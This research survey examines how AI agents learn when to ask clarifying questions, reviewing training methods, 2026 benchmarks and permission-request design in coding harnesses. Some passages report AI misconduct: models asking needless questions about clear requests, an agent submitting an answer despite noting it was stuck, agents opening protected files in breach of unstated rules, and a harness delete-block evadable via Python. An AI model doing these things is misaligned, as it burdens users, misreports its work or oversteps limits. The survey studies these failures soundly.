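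The models in the last three rows ask every time, and they also did much better on questions with only one correct answer. Llama 2's score on these rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Part of this improvement may come from hints, since the simulated user knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues discard replies that contain the answer, but a reply can still narrow down the possibilities. A real user who wants to know a fact usually can't give such hints.

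The gain was much smaller when the model could choose whether to ask. A version of Llama 2 trained to make this choice answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of questions was picked at random for direct answers. Its choices matched the human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The method evidently improved the models' questions much more than their judgment of when to ask them.

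### Learning from selected conversations

STaR-GATE replaces ratings with a comparison to an ideal answer. GPT-4 reads a user's profile and a request, such as which wine to serve with steak, and writes the ideal answer for that user. A smaller model that cannot see the profile then holds ten short conversations with another model that plays the user. For request $t$ and ideal answer $g$, training keeps the conversation

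$$s^* = \arg\max_s \log p_0(g \mid t, s),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the small model before any training. The small model trains on the questions in the selected conversations, and the process repeats. After two rounds, its answers won 72% of comparisons with those of the original model.

Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model trained only on questions may lose the ability to answer and keep asking, so they also trained it on its final answers in the selected conversations. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model began to make things up, probably because those answers relied on profile details that had not come up in the conversation. The training data also had no requests that the model should have answered without asking, since every user had a hidden profile that could improve the answer.

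*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which uses conversations in which human labels show whether the right next step is to ask or to answer. Each training pair has a good reply that takes the right step and a bad reply, written by a language model, that takes the wrong one. During training, the model also produces its own reply. If it takes the wrong step, its reply becomes the bad example. If it takes the right step, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the resulting exchange becomes the good example only if the final answer is acceptable.

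The update uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from pairs. With $y_w$ as the good reply, $y_l$ as the bad one and $x$ as the conversation so far, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the original model.

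With only 50 training conversations about financial tables, ACT scored 82.2 macro F1 at choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Macro F1 gives the two choices equal weight. The quality score for answers given after a clarifying question rose from 43.5 to 57.2. Without the simulated continuations, it rose only to 50.1, so they help the model use the replies it gets.

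Deciding whether to ask was harder to learn on a set of reading-comprehension questions. With 250 conversations, ACT had an accuracy of 86.2% and a macro F1 of 53.3. A competing method had a higher accuracy, 88.0%, but a macro F1 of 46.8, which is what a model that never asks would get if 12% of the questions needed clarification. ACT's macro F1 was therefore only slightly better than that of never asking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels for which questions need clarification may be wrong, so the model could learn to ask needlessly.

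### Rewards from simulated future turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do without labels for when to ask. For each candidate reply, they simulate the next few turns with a language model playing the user, score the resulting conversations and average the scores. The score of a conversation is

$$R = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J,$$

where $S$ measures success at the task, $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token, and $J$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

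In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a full program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks which settings the user prefers. A model that judged the replies on helpfulness rated the program higher, but the question did better when the replies were judged using simulated future turns.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way outperformed the same model given a prompt that encouraged questions. Its programs passed their tests 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0%, and it solved 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. Its conversations were also shorter. But it asked more often when nothing was missing. On the reading-comprehension dataset that Chen and colleagues used, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original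 model, and on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The model had trained only on coding tasks, so these results also show that a tendency to ask can carry over to other kinds of request.

### Rewarding the question itself

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different replies and repeats those that earn more reward. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with two parts. The first checks that the output contains reasoning and a question, each correctly marked, and the second is a language model's rating of the question's relevance, clarity and precision. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its completion rate on simulated booking tasks from 25.6% to 46.2% and cut the average number of turns from 8.1 to 5.8. Direct preference optimisation on pairs of conversations with and without questions did about as well, with a completion rate of 45.7%.

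This reward does not penalise needless questions, as Acikgoz and colleagues point out. They built the training conversations to contain ambiguities and drew the test tasks from the same source, so the results do not show how the model handles a clear request. In the study of information gain described earlier, Deng and colleagues found that training on ratings of question quality made an agent less successful.

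Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for deciding to ask and for asking well. Their method, CIGAsk, repeats the following loop:

1. **Prompt.** The model receives a financial table and a question about it. It can reason, ask one thing at a time or answer. In one case the user wants the amount of a tax loss carried forward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.
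2. **Simulated user.** GPT-4o plays the user and knows that the question is about 2019, but it may not reveal any amounts. It answers only the point the model asks about, in under 20 words. If the model asks which period the user means, it says 2019. If the model only asks for more context, it repeats the request.
3. **Reward.** The final answer earns up to 1 for matching the correct one. If the request was ambiguous, the model gets another 0.3 for having asked or loses 0.3 for not having asked. If the request was clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for not asking. Each question also earns a reward based on how much the user's reply $u$ helped:

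$$\text{IG} = \log P_0(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_0(y^* \mid h).$$

4. **Update.** The model runs through each prompt five times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned an above-average reward.

In the third step, $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the conversation without the reply, and $P_0$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the model. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 90%, IG is log 3, or about 1.1. The method multiplies this by 0.3, which gives the question a value of about 0.33.

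Suppose that in the five runs for the tax question, the model asks a precise question and then answers correctly once, asks a vague question and then answers wrongly once, guesses correctly once and guesses wrongly twice. Without the reward for the reply, these runs earn 1.3, 0.3, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3. The update subtracts the average, 0.34, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.61. This gives about +1.6 for the precise question, −0.1 for the vague question, +0.6 for the correct guess and −1.0 for each wrong guess. The method standardises the rewards for replies separately, comparing questions only with each other, so these rewards teach the model which question to ask, while the bonus of 0.3 teaches it whether to ask.

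Li and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the resulting 7-billion-parameter models on 1,952 questions:

| Reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No bonus or penalty for asking | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No reward for useful replies | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The full method had the best answers, but it also asked the most needless questions. About 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 1,000 requests the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Roughly three in five of the requests it asked about would be clear. Prompting the original model to decide for itself when to ask was worse, since it asked about 41% of clear requests and only 33% of ambiguous ones. When the same training started from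 Gemma 2, the model asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so the reward alone does not determine how selective a model becomes.

### Measuring what a question adds

A conversation with a question in it may succeed even though the agent would have done just as well without asking. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare asking with carrying on from the same point. They train the agent together with a controller, a small network that predicts how much each question would help:

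1. **Prompt.** The agent is partway through a task, such as planning a trip. A fixed component lists up to six missing details, such as the dates or the budget, and another turns each into a question.
2. **Simulated user.** The agent completes the task five times from this point, with a language model playing a user whose goal stays the same. Two runs carry on normally, two begin with a question that the controller helped to choose, and one begins with a different question. The agent may still ask questions of its own in any of them.
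3. **Reward.** Each run earns the task score minus any penalty the benchmark sets for questions. The value of a question is the difference between the averages:

$$\hat{g} = \bar{U}_{\text{ask}} - \bar{U}_{\text{carry on}}.$$

4. **Update.** The controller learns to predict $\hat{g}$, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the runs that did better than carrying on. New runs then supply new values, because a question may become more or less useful as the agent improves.

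If the two normal runs score 0.4 and 0.6 and the two runs with a question about dates score 0.7 and 0.9, the question has a value of 0.3. If the run with a question about the budget scores 0.5, that question has no value, even though the agent may have learned something about the user.

The controller affects which questions appear in training, so the update has to reweight their results. If the agent alone would ask about dates 20% of the time, but this question has an 80% chance of being in the batch, its results get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The predicted value accounts for the possibility that the agent will misuse the answer, which the usual value-of-information rule does not.

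With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, while the best alternative scored 50.5%. On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions, it correctly chose whether to ask 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 67.9% for CollabLLM's method and 66.1% for ACT. Most of its other leads were under three points. On questions with missing information, its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning shrank from 8.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

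CLEAT did not eliminate needless questions either. On IN3, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than that, so it must also have asked for clarification on more than 16% of complete instructions.

### Guessing, needless questions and the price of asking

In the test by Li and colleagues, a model rewarded only for its final answer asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. One reason is that guesses often succeed. Another is that a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn that asking helps. If it asks in 1% of runs, about 95% of groups of five runs contain no question, so the training update can't compare asking with guessing in those groups.

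CLEAT's reward also depends only on how the conversation turns out, though on IN3 this includes credit for uncovering missing details. Its results suggest that lack of practice asking questions is a large part of the problem. On IN3, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the agent's accuracy in deciding whether to ask from 65.7% to 66.1%, while CLEAT, which makes the agent try questions during training, raised it to 84.0%.

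Rewards for asking have the opposite risk. They can make a question worthwhile to the model even if the answer changes nothing, unless the training also puts a price on questions. Suppose a correct result earns 1, and asking raises the chance of a correct result from $p$ to 95%. At a price of $c$, the model should ask if $0.95 - p > c$. With no price, it should ask even when it is 94% sure. With a price of 0.1, it should ask only when it is less than 85% sure, and with a price of 0.5, only below 45%. The methods set this price in very different ways:

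| Method | Price of a question during training |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None, but a direct answer wins ties |
| STaR-GATE | None |
| ACT | None, but asking where the label says "answer" counts as a bad reply |
| CollabLLM | A penalty per token, up to a total of 1 |
| SpeakRL | None |
| CIGAsk | 0.3 for asking about a clear request, none for an ambiguous one |
| CLEAT | Set by the benchmark, and zero if it sets none |

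CollabLLM caps its penalty for conversation length, so once a conversation reaches the cap, further questions add no penalty. CIGAsk applies its penalty once per conversation, so a second or third question doesn't increase it. Li and colleagues also tried setting the bonus and penalty to 0.1 and to 0.5. Both values led to worse answers than 0.3 and to fewer questions on both ambiguous and clear requests. But they trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. None of these penalties is based on measurements of how much an interruption bothers a real person.

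### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users in these experiments answer almost every question immediately, and they usually know what they want. Some are designed to be less helpful. In CIGAsk's training, GPT-4o simulates a user who won't volunteer information but doesn't ignore questions, lose patience or change their mind.

Models can learn to ask fewer questions if the simulated user they train with is unreliable. Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, and its answers were much worse. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulator's reply matched the user's real intent only once, while the larger one's did every time. Asking is less useful when the answers are often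 wrong, but a model trained this way may ask too little when a user answers correctly.

The opposite mistake, asking too often, is probably more common because most simulated users are so cooperative. Suppose a question raises the task score by 0.3 when the user replies, and each interruption carries a penalty of 0.2. In a simulation where the user always replies, asking has a net benefit of 0.1. If real users reply only 60% of the time and the agent otherwise carries on as before, the expected gain falls to 0.18, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should not ask. CLEAT's controller would still recommend the question, since it estimates the benefit from simulated replies. Huang and colleagues note that their method needs to replay a conversation several times from the same point, which is hard to do with real people.

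Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model, CollabLLM. They report that satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. Participants also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Some praised CollabLLM for making them think of things they had not considered, though one complained of having to repeat information.

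The workers received $10 per conversation and had to complete at least eight turns, so they could not ignore the assistant's questions and leave. They also started with only a rough idea of what to write, which makes questions unusually helpful. People who delegate a coding task and step away may find the same questions much less welcome.

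## How well current agents ask when a task is underspecified

A user who delegates a task and steps away relies on the agent to notice what the request left out. The training experiments mostly used small models and short conversations. Several benchmarks from 2026 test larger models on longer tasks, where the agent may discover a gap only after reading files, opening websites or querying a database.

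Benchmark results seem to conflict. On one benchmark, the best agents now pass about 80% of tasks, roughly twice the rate of the best model in the benchmark's first tests in April. On others, agents of similar strength rarely ask anything.

### Hidden gaps in coding and database tasks

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could already solve, and created three to five gaps in each. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", a region that different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

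Trinh and colleagues wanted these gaps to be ones the agent could not fill alone, so they rejected any that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. Most gaps also become visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database for a database task, but 11% when it had only the task description.

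According to Scale Labs' page of current results, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, each agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it cannot find something out itself. A language model plays this person. If a question targets one of the gaps in the task, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets only the words "irrelevant question". A vague request for more detail therefore gets the agent no information, and a question that covers two gaps resolves only one.

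Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. If $P$ is the share of questions that target a gap, and $R$ is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, then

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a task has four gaps, and the agent asks five questions, three of which resolve different gaps. Then $P$ is 60%, $R$ is 75% and Ask-F1 is 67%. If an agent resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, $R$ is 80% but $P$ is only 8%, so Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A simple average of $P$ and $R$ would be 44%, which would make indiscriminate asking look much better.

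A correct solution requires resolving every gap, so the agent in the first example still fails its task. The tasks are therefore much harder than the share of resolved gaps suggests. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in only 14% of runs. Trinh and colleagues count a task as passed if any of three runs succeeds, which would raise that figure to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and passed 39% of those tasks.

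Across both kinds of task, the four models in the main experiment passed 75% to 89% when they had all the information from the start, and 4% to 24% when they had to ask for it:

| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
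| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

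The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. GPT-5.4, for example, ignored the word "mentorship" when told to find mentorship badges and searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but almost two thirds of them did not elicit the missing information. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

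Trinh and colleagues think these patterns are stable properties of the models. The table only partly supports this, since Claude had the highest Ask-F1 of the four models on database tasks and the lowest on coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models tend to fall back on common engineering practice in coding tasks, whereas an undefined business term in a database question is easier to recognise as missing information.

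### Training on the metric

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B using a reward based on Ask-F1. The model earns 0.3 for each question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap. At the end of the task, it also earns the share of gaps it found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. The 0.1 penalty is small compared with the burden of most real interruptions.

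After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and passed more of the 30 held-out tasks of that type. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

A simpler possibility is that the model may partly have learned to expect gaps, because every task in training and testing had at least three. The reward has no penalty like CIGAsk's for asking about a clear request, and the experiment did not measure how often the trained model would ask questions when a request was complete.

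### The ranking in December 2026

Models have improved a great deal on HiL-Bench since April. These are some of the 41 entries in the ranking from Scale Labs:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT 6.1 Terra | 68.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% |
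| GPT 5.4 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 4.3% |

The scores are almost certainly pass rates, not Ask-F1. The top score, 79.67%, corresponds to 239 of 300 tasks, and its stated margin of 4.17 points is exactly the distance to the upper end of a standard 95% interval for that proportion. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% here but 24% in the paper by Trinh and colleagues, so something about the test must have changed, and these scores are comparable only with each other. The page's commentary still describes the older results.

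Agents that don't ask should almost never pass, so a score near 80% suggests that the best agents now find every gap in most tasks, in at least some of their runs. But newer models have not always scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Claude Opus 4.7's 41.7%, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT 5.5.

A pass rate also does not account for how many questions an agent asks. An agent that resolves four gaps with four questions gets the same credit as one that needs 40, so the ranking does not show whether newer agents have become more selective or just ask more. Trinh and colleagues have also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers can train on these or on similar ones.

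### Gaps that do not interrupt the work

Every gap in HiL-Bench prevents a correct solution. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes gaps that an agent can pass over without noticing. It has 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or scheduling meetings, each in seven versions. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which records it may open.

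Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its context and carries out its actions. In the table, a run succeeds if the agent completes the task and respects the constraints of the complete version, even if the request did not mention them.

| What the request lacked | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Asked |
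|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the constraints were missing, agents completed as many tasks as when they had full information, but every completed run broke at least one unstated rule. They asked for clarification only 4.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing. An agent can't get far without a goal, so a missing goal is hard to overlook. If only a restriction is missing, the instructions look complete and the agent has no apparent reason to ask, even if it calculates the value of information.

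The 4.7% figure probably makes the agents look more careless than they were. In the scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints omits this rule, removes the warnings from the tool descriptions, and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, yet opening the material still counts as a violation. A conscientious human assistant might well have opened it too, so the result is clearer evidence of the risk of leaving rules unstated than of poor judgment by the agents.

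Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. Estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. Agents asked in just 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, and about 65% of those would have succeeded with full information, which gives the 3.2%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one answer fills every gap and ignores rules the agent broke before asking.

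How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. But not every model asked more with NullClaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with NullClaw and 3% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in about 10% with NullClaw and 19% with OpenClaw. The experiment does not show which features of the harnesses caused these differences. One plausible factor is whether a harness is set up for conversation, since Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode.

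### Questions about what the user has already said

Asking helps only if the question is about missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played users of different ages, incomes and expertise, and rewrote each task as those users might phrase it. The rewritten request could omit requirements, and the agent could ask up to five questions.

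Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions asked across all nine models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been deliberate confirmation. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents usually asked when the user had asked to review the result first.

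Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on the rewritten requests hardly changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. When the original instruction for an action was already complete, the rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with constraints that the task did not contain. In another case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed.

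These results understate what good questions could achieve with reliable users. Even so, the main problem was that the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong, which happened in 59.9% of the cases where rewording lowered the score. In only 17.1% of those cases did the agent lose points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned.

### With and without an instruction to ask

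Agents ask much more when asking is an explicit part of the task. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and must clarify it before writing any code. One language model plays the client, and another checks each reply before the agent sees it. Once the agent ends the conversation, it must build the software without further help.

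GPT-6 Astra did best, with software that passed every test on 67% of projects, while the other eight models managed between 39% and 63%. For two of the smaller models, Li and colleagues measured how much the conversation contributed:

| Model | No conversation | With clarification | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Clarification thus recovered 62% of what GPT-5.6 Luna lost from the incomplete request, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. But even with every requirement in writing, more than a quarter of the projects failed for at least one of the two models, so missing information was not the only problem. Agents also misunderstood some answers. In a separate test of what they had learned, models misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed.

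In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with sources. From researchers' real conversations, they identified three things that people often leave out: the scope of the question, the precise technical terms and their preferences for the answer. They then removed these details from existing benchmark questions and gave the agents no hint that a request might be incomplete.

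When all three kinds of detail were removed, two specialised agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, asked for clarification in at most 2% of runs. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13% to 18%. In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their reports met far fewer of the original requirements, and scores on one of the three sets of questions were 60% to 65% lower. Some loss is unavoidable when this much detail is removed.

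The damage can be hard for a reader to see, because the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. The report was still about the drug and cited sources, so a reader might not realise that it answered a different question.

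### Why progress looks so uneven

Differences between the models tested explain some of the contrast. The deep research study used two small specialised models and GPT-5.4, which is also weak on HiL-Bench. But several models appear in more than one benchmark, and the contrast remains:

| Model | HiL-Bench, tasks passed | SWE-Clar, projects passed | AM-Bench, asked in incomplete versions | PersonaCUABench, asked in information tasks |
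|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 67% | – | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61% | – | – | under 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | – | – | 12% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58% | 54% | 15% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 57% | 13% | – |

A model that finds most hidden gaps on HiL-Bench may hardly ask at all elsewhere. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 61% of the HiL-Bench tasks, which it could not have done without asking, but it rarely asked when simulated users left out what they wanted from a web search. The columns measure different things, so comparing their numbers does not show how much better a model is in one setting than another.

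One likely reason for the difference is that some agents are told to ask. Agents in HiL-Bench are told that a knowledgeable person is available and when to ask them, and agents in SWE-Clar must clarify before they start. Agents in PersonaCUABench had a tool for asking, but most models seldom used it. An instruction is not sufficient, since GPT-5.4 passed only 9.7% of the HiL-Bench tasks even with one. None of the five studies changed only the instruction, so its effect is uncertain. A developer could easily test it by running the same agent with and without a sentence saying that the user is available.

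How the simulated person responds may also affect results. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on SWE-Clar than on HiL-Bench. In SWE-Clar, the client answers broad questions, and the agent can ask as many as it likes in a phase set aside for questions. In HiL-Bench, the agent must recognise each gap while working and ask about exactly that gap. Real users don't reliably fit either pattern.

How much better asking can help depends on what the request leaves out. HiL-Bench rewards an agent for noticing that it cannot finish a task correctly, and every task contains some sign of this. An unstated rule about which files are private gives no such sign, so a high HiL-Bench score is little evidence that an agent would ask before opening private files. Huang and colleagues advise users who have little time to write instructions to state constraints first. In their experiment, agents respected the constraints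 in 98.7% of runs when the request was complete, and in 92% to 94% when only the goal or the context was unclear or missing.

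## Asking permission before acting, and how people respond

Even when a request needs no clarification, an agent may reach a step the user would want to approve first, such as deleting files or making a payment. Asking permission protects the user only if the agent asks at the right moment and the user thinks before answering.

### Where a request comes from

Some requests come from fixed rules in the harness, which checks each action before running it and pauses for certain kinds regardless of what the model thinks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules of six coding harnesses for their built-in file tools:

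| Harness | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, forbid writing |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Forbid |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Forbid |

So the same edit to a project file would trigger a permission request in three of the harnesses but not in the other three. Fixed rules are predictable, but many depend only on how a command is written. If a harness blocks the usual delete command, an agent may still be able to delete the file with a line of Python.

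The model can also decide for itself that an action needs consent. This can cover cases that no developer thought to list, but it fails when the model doesn't notice the risk. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, combines the two methods. Its developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask.

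*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual three tiers of approval. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions, such as reading a file, and only logs them. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. For actions that are costly or irreversible, it waits for the user to approve, reject or change them.

A permission request typically shows the command the agent will run if approved. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) adds that the harness's own reason for the request should come first. This makes sense because the harness treats the model's output as untrusted.

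Users may learn little from seeing the command alone. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user told Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which can change other files too. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

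### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people's use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was to approve each action manually. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

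Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave sooner.

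On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical background | 32% |
| To run tests or collect other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
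| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to get approval only about one time in nine. Users interrupted Claude mostly to steer the work or save time, so more frequent interruptions don't by themselves show that users catch dangerous actions.

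Claude also classified the data in this study, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The figures come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and they can test that work before releasing it.

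Newer figures suggest that many users avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

### Approval fatigue

The same post reports that users approve 97% of individual requests, up from the earlier 93%. Most requests may well be harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge. A plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command, so the contrast is only suggestive.

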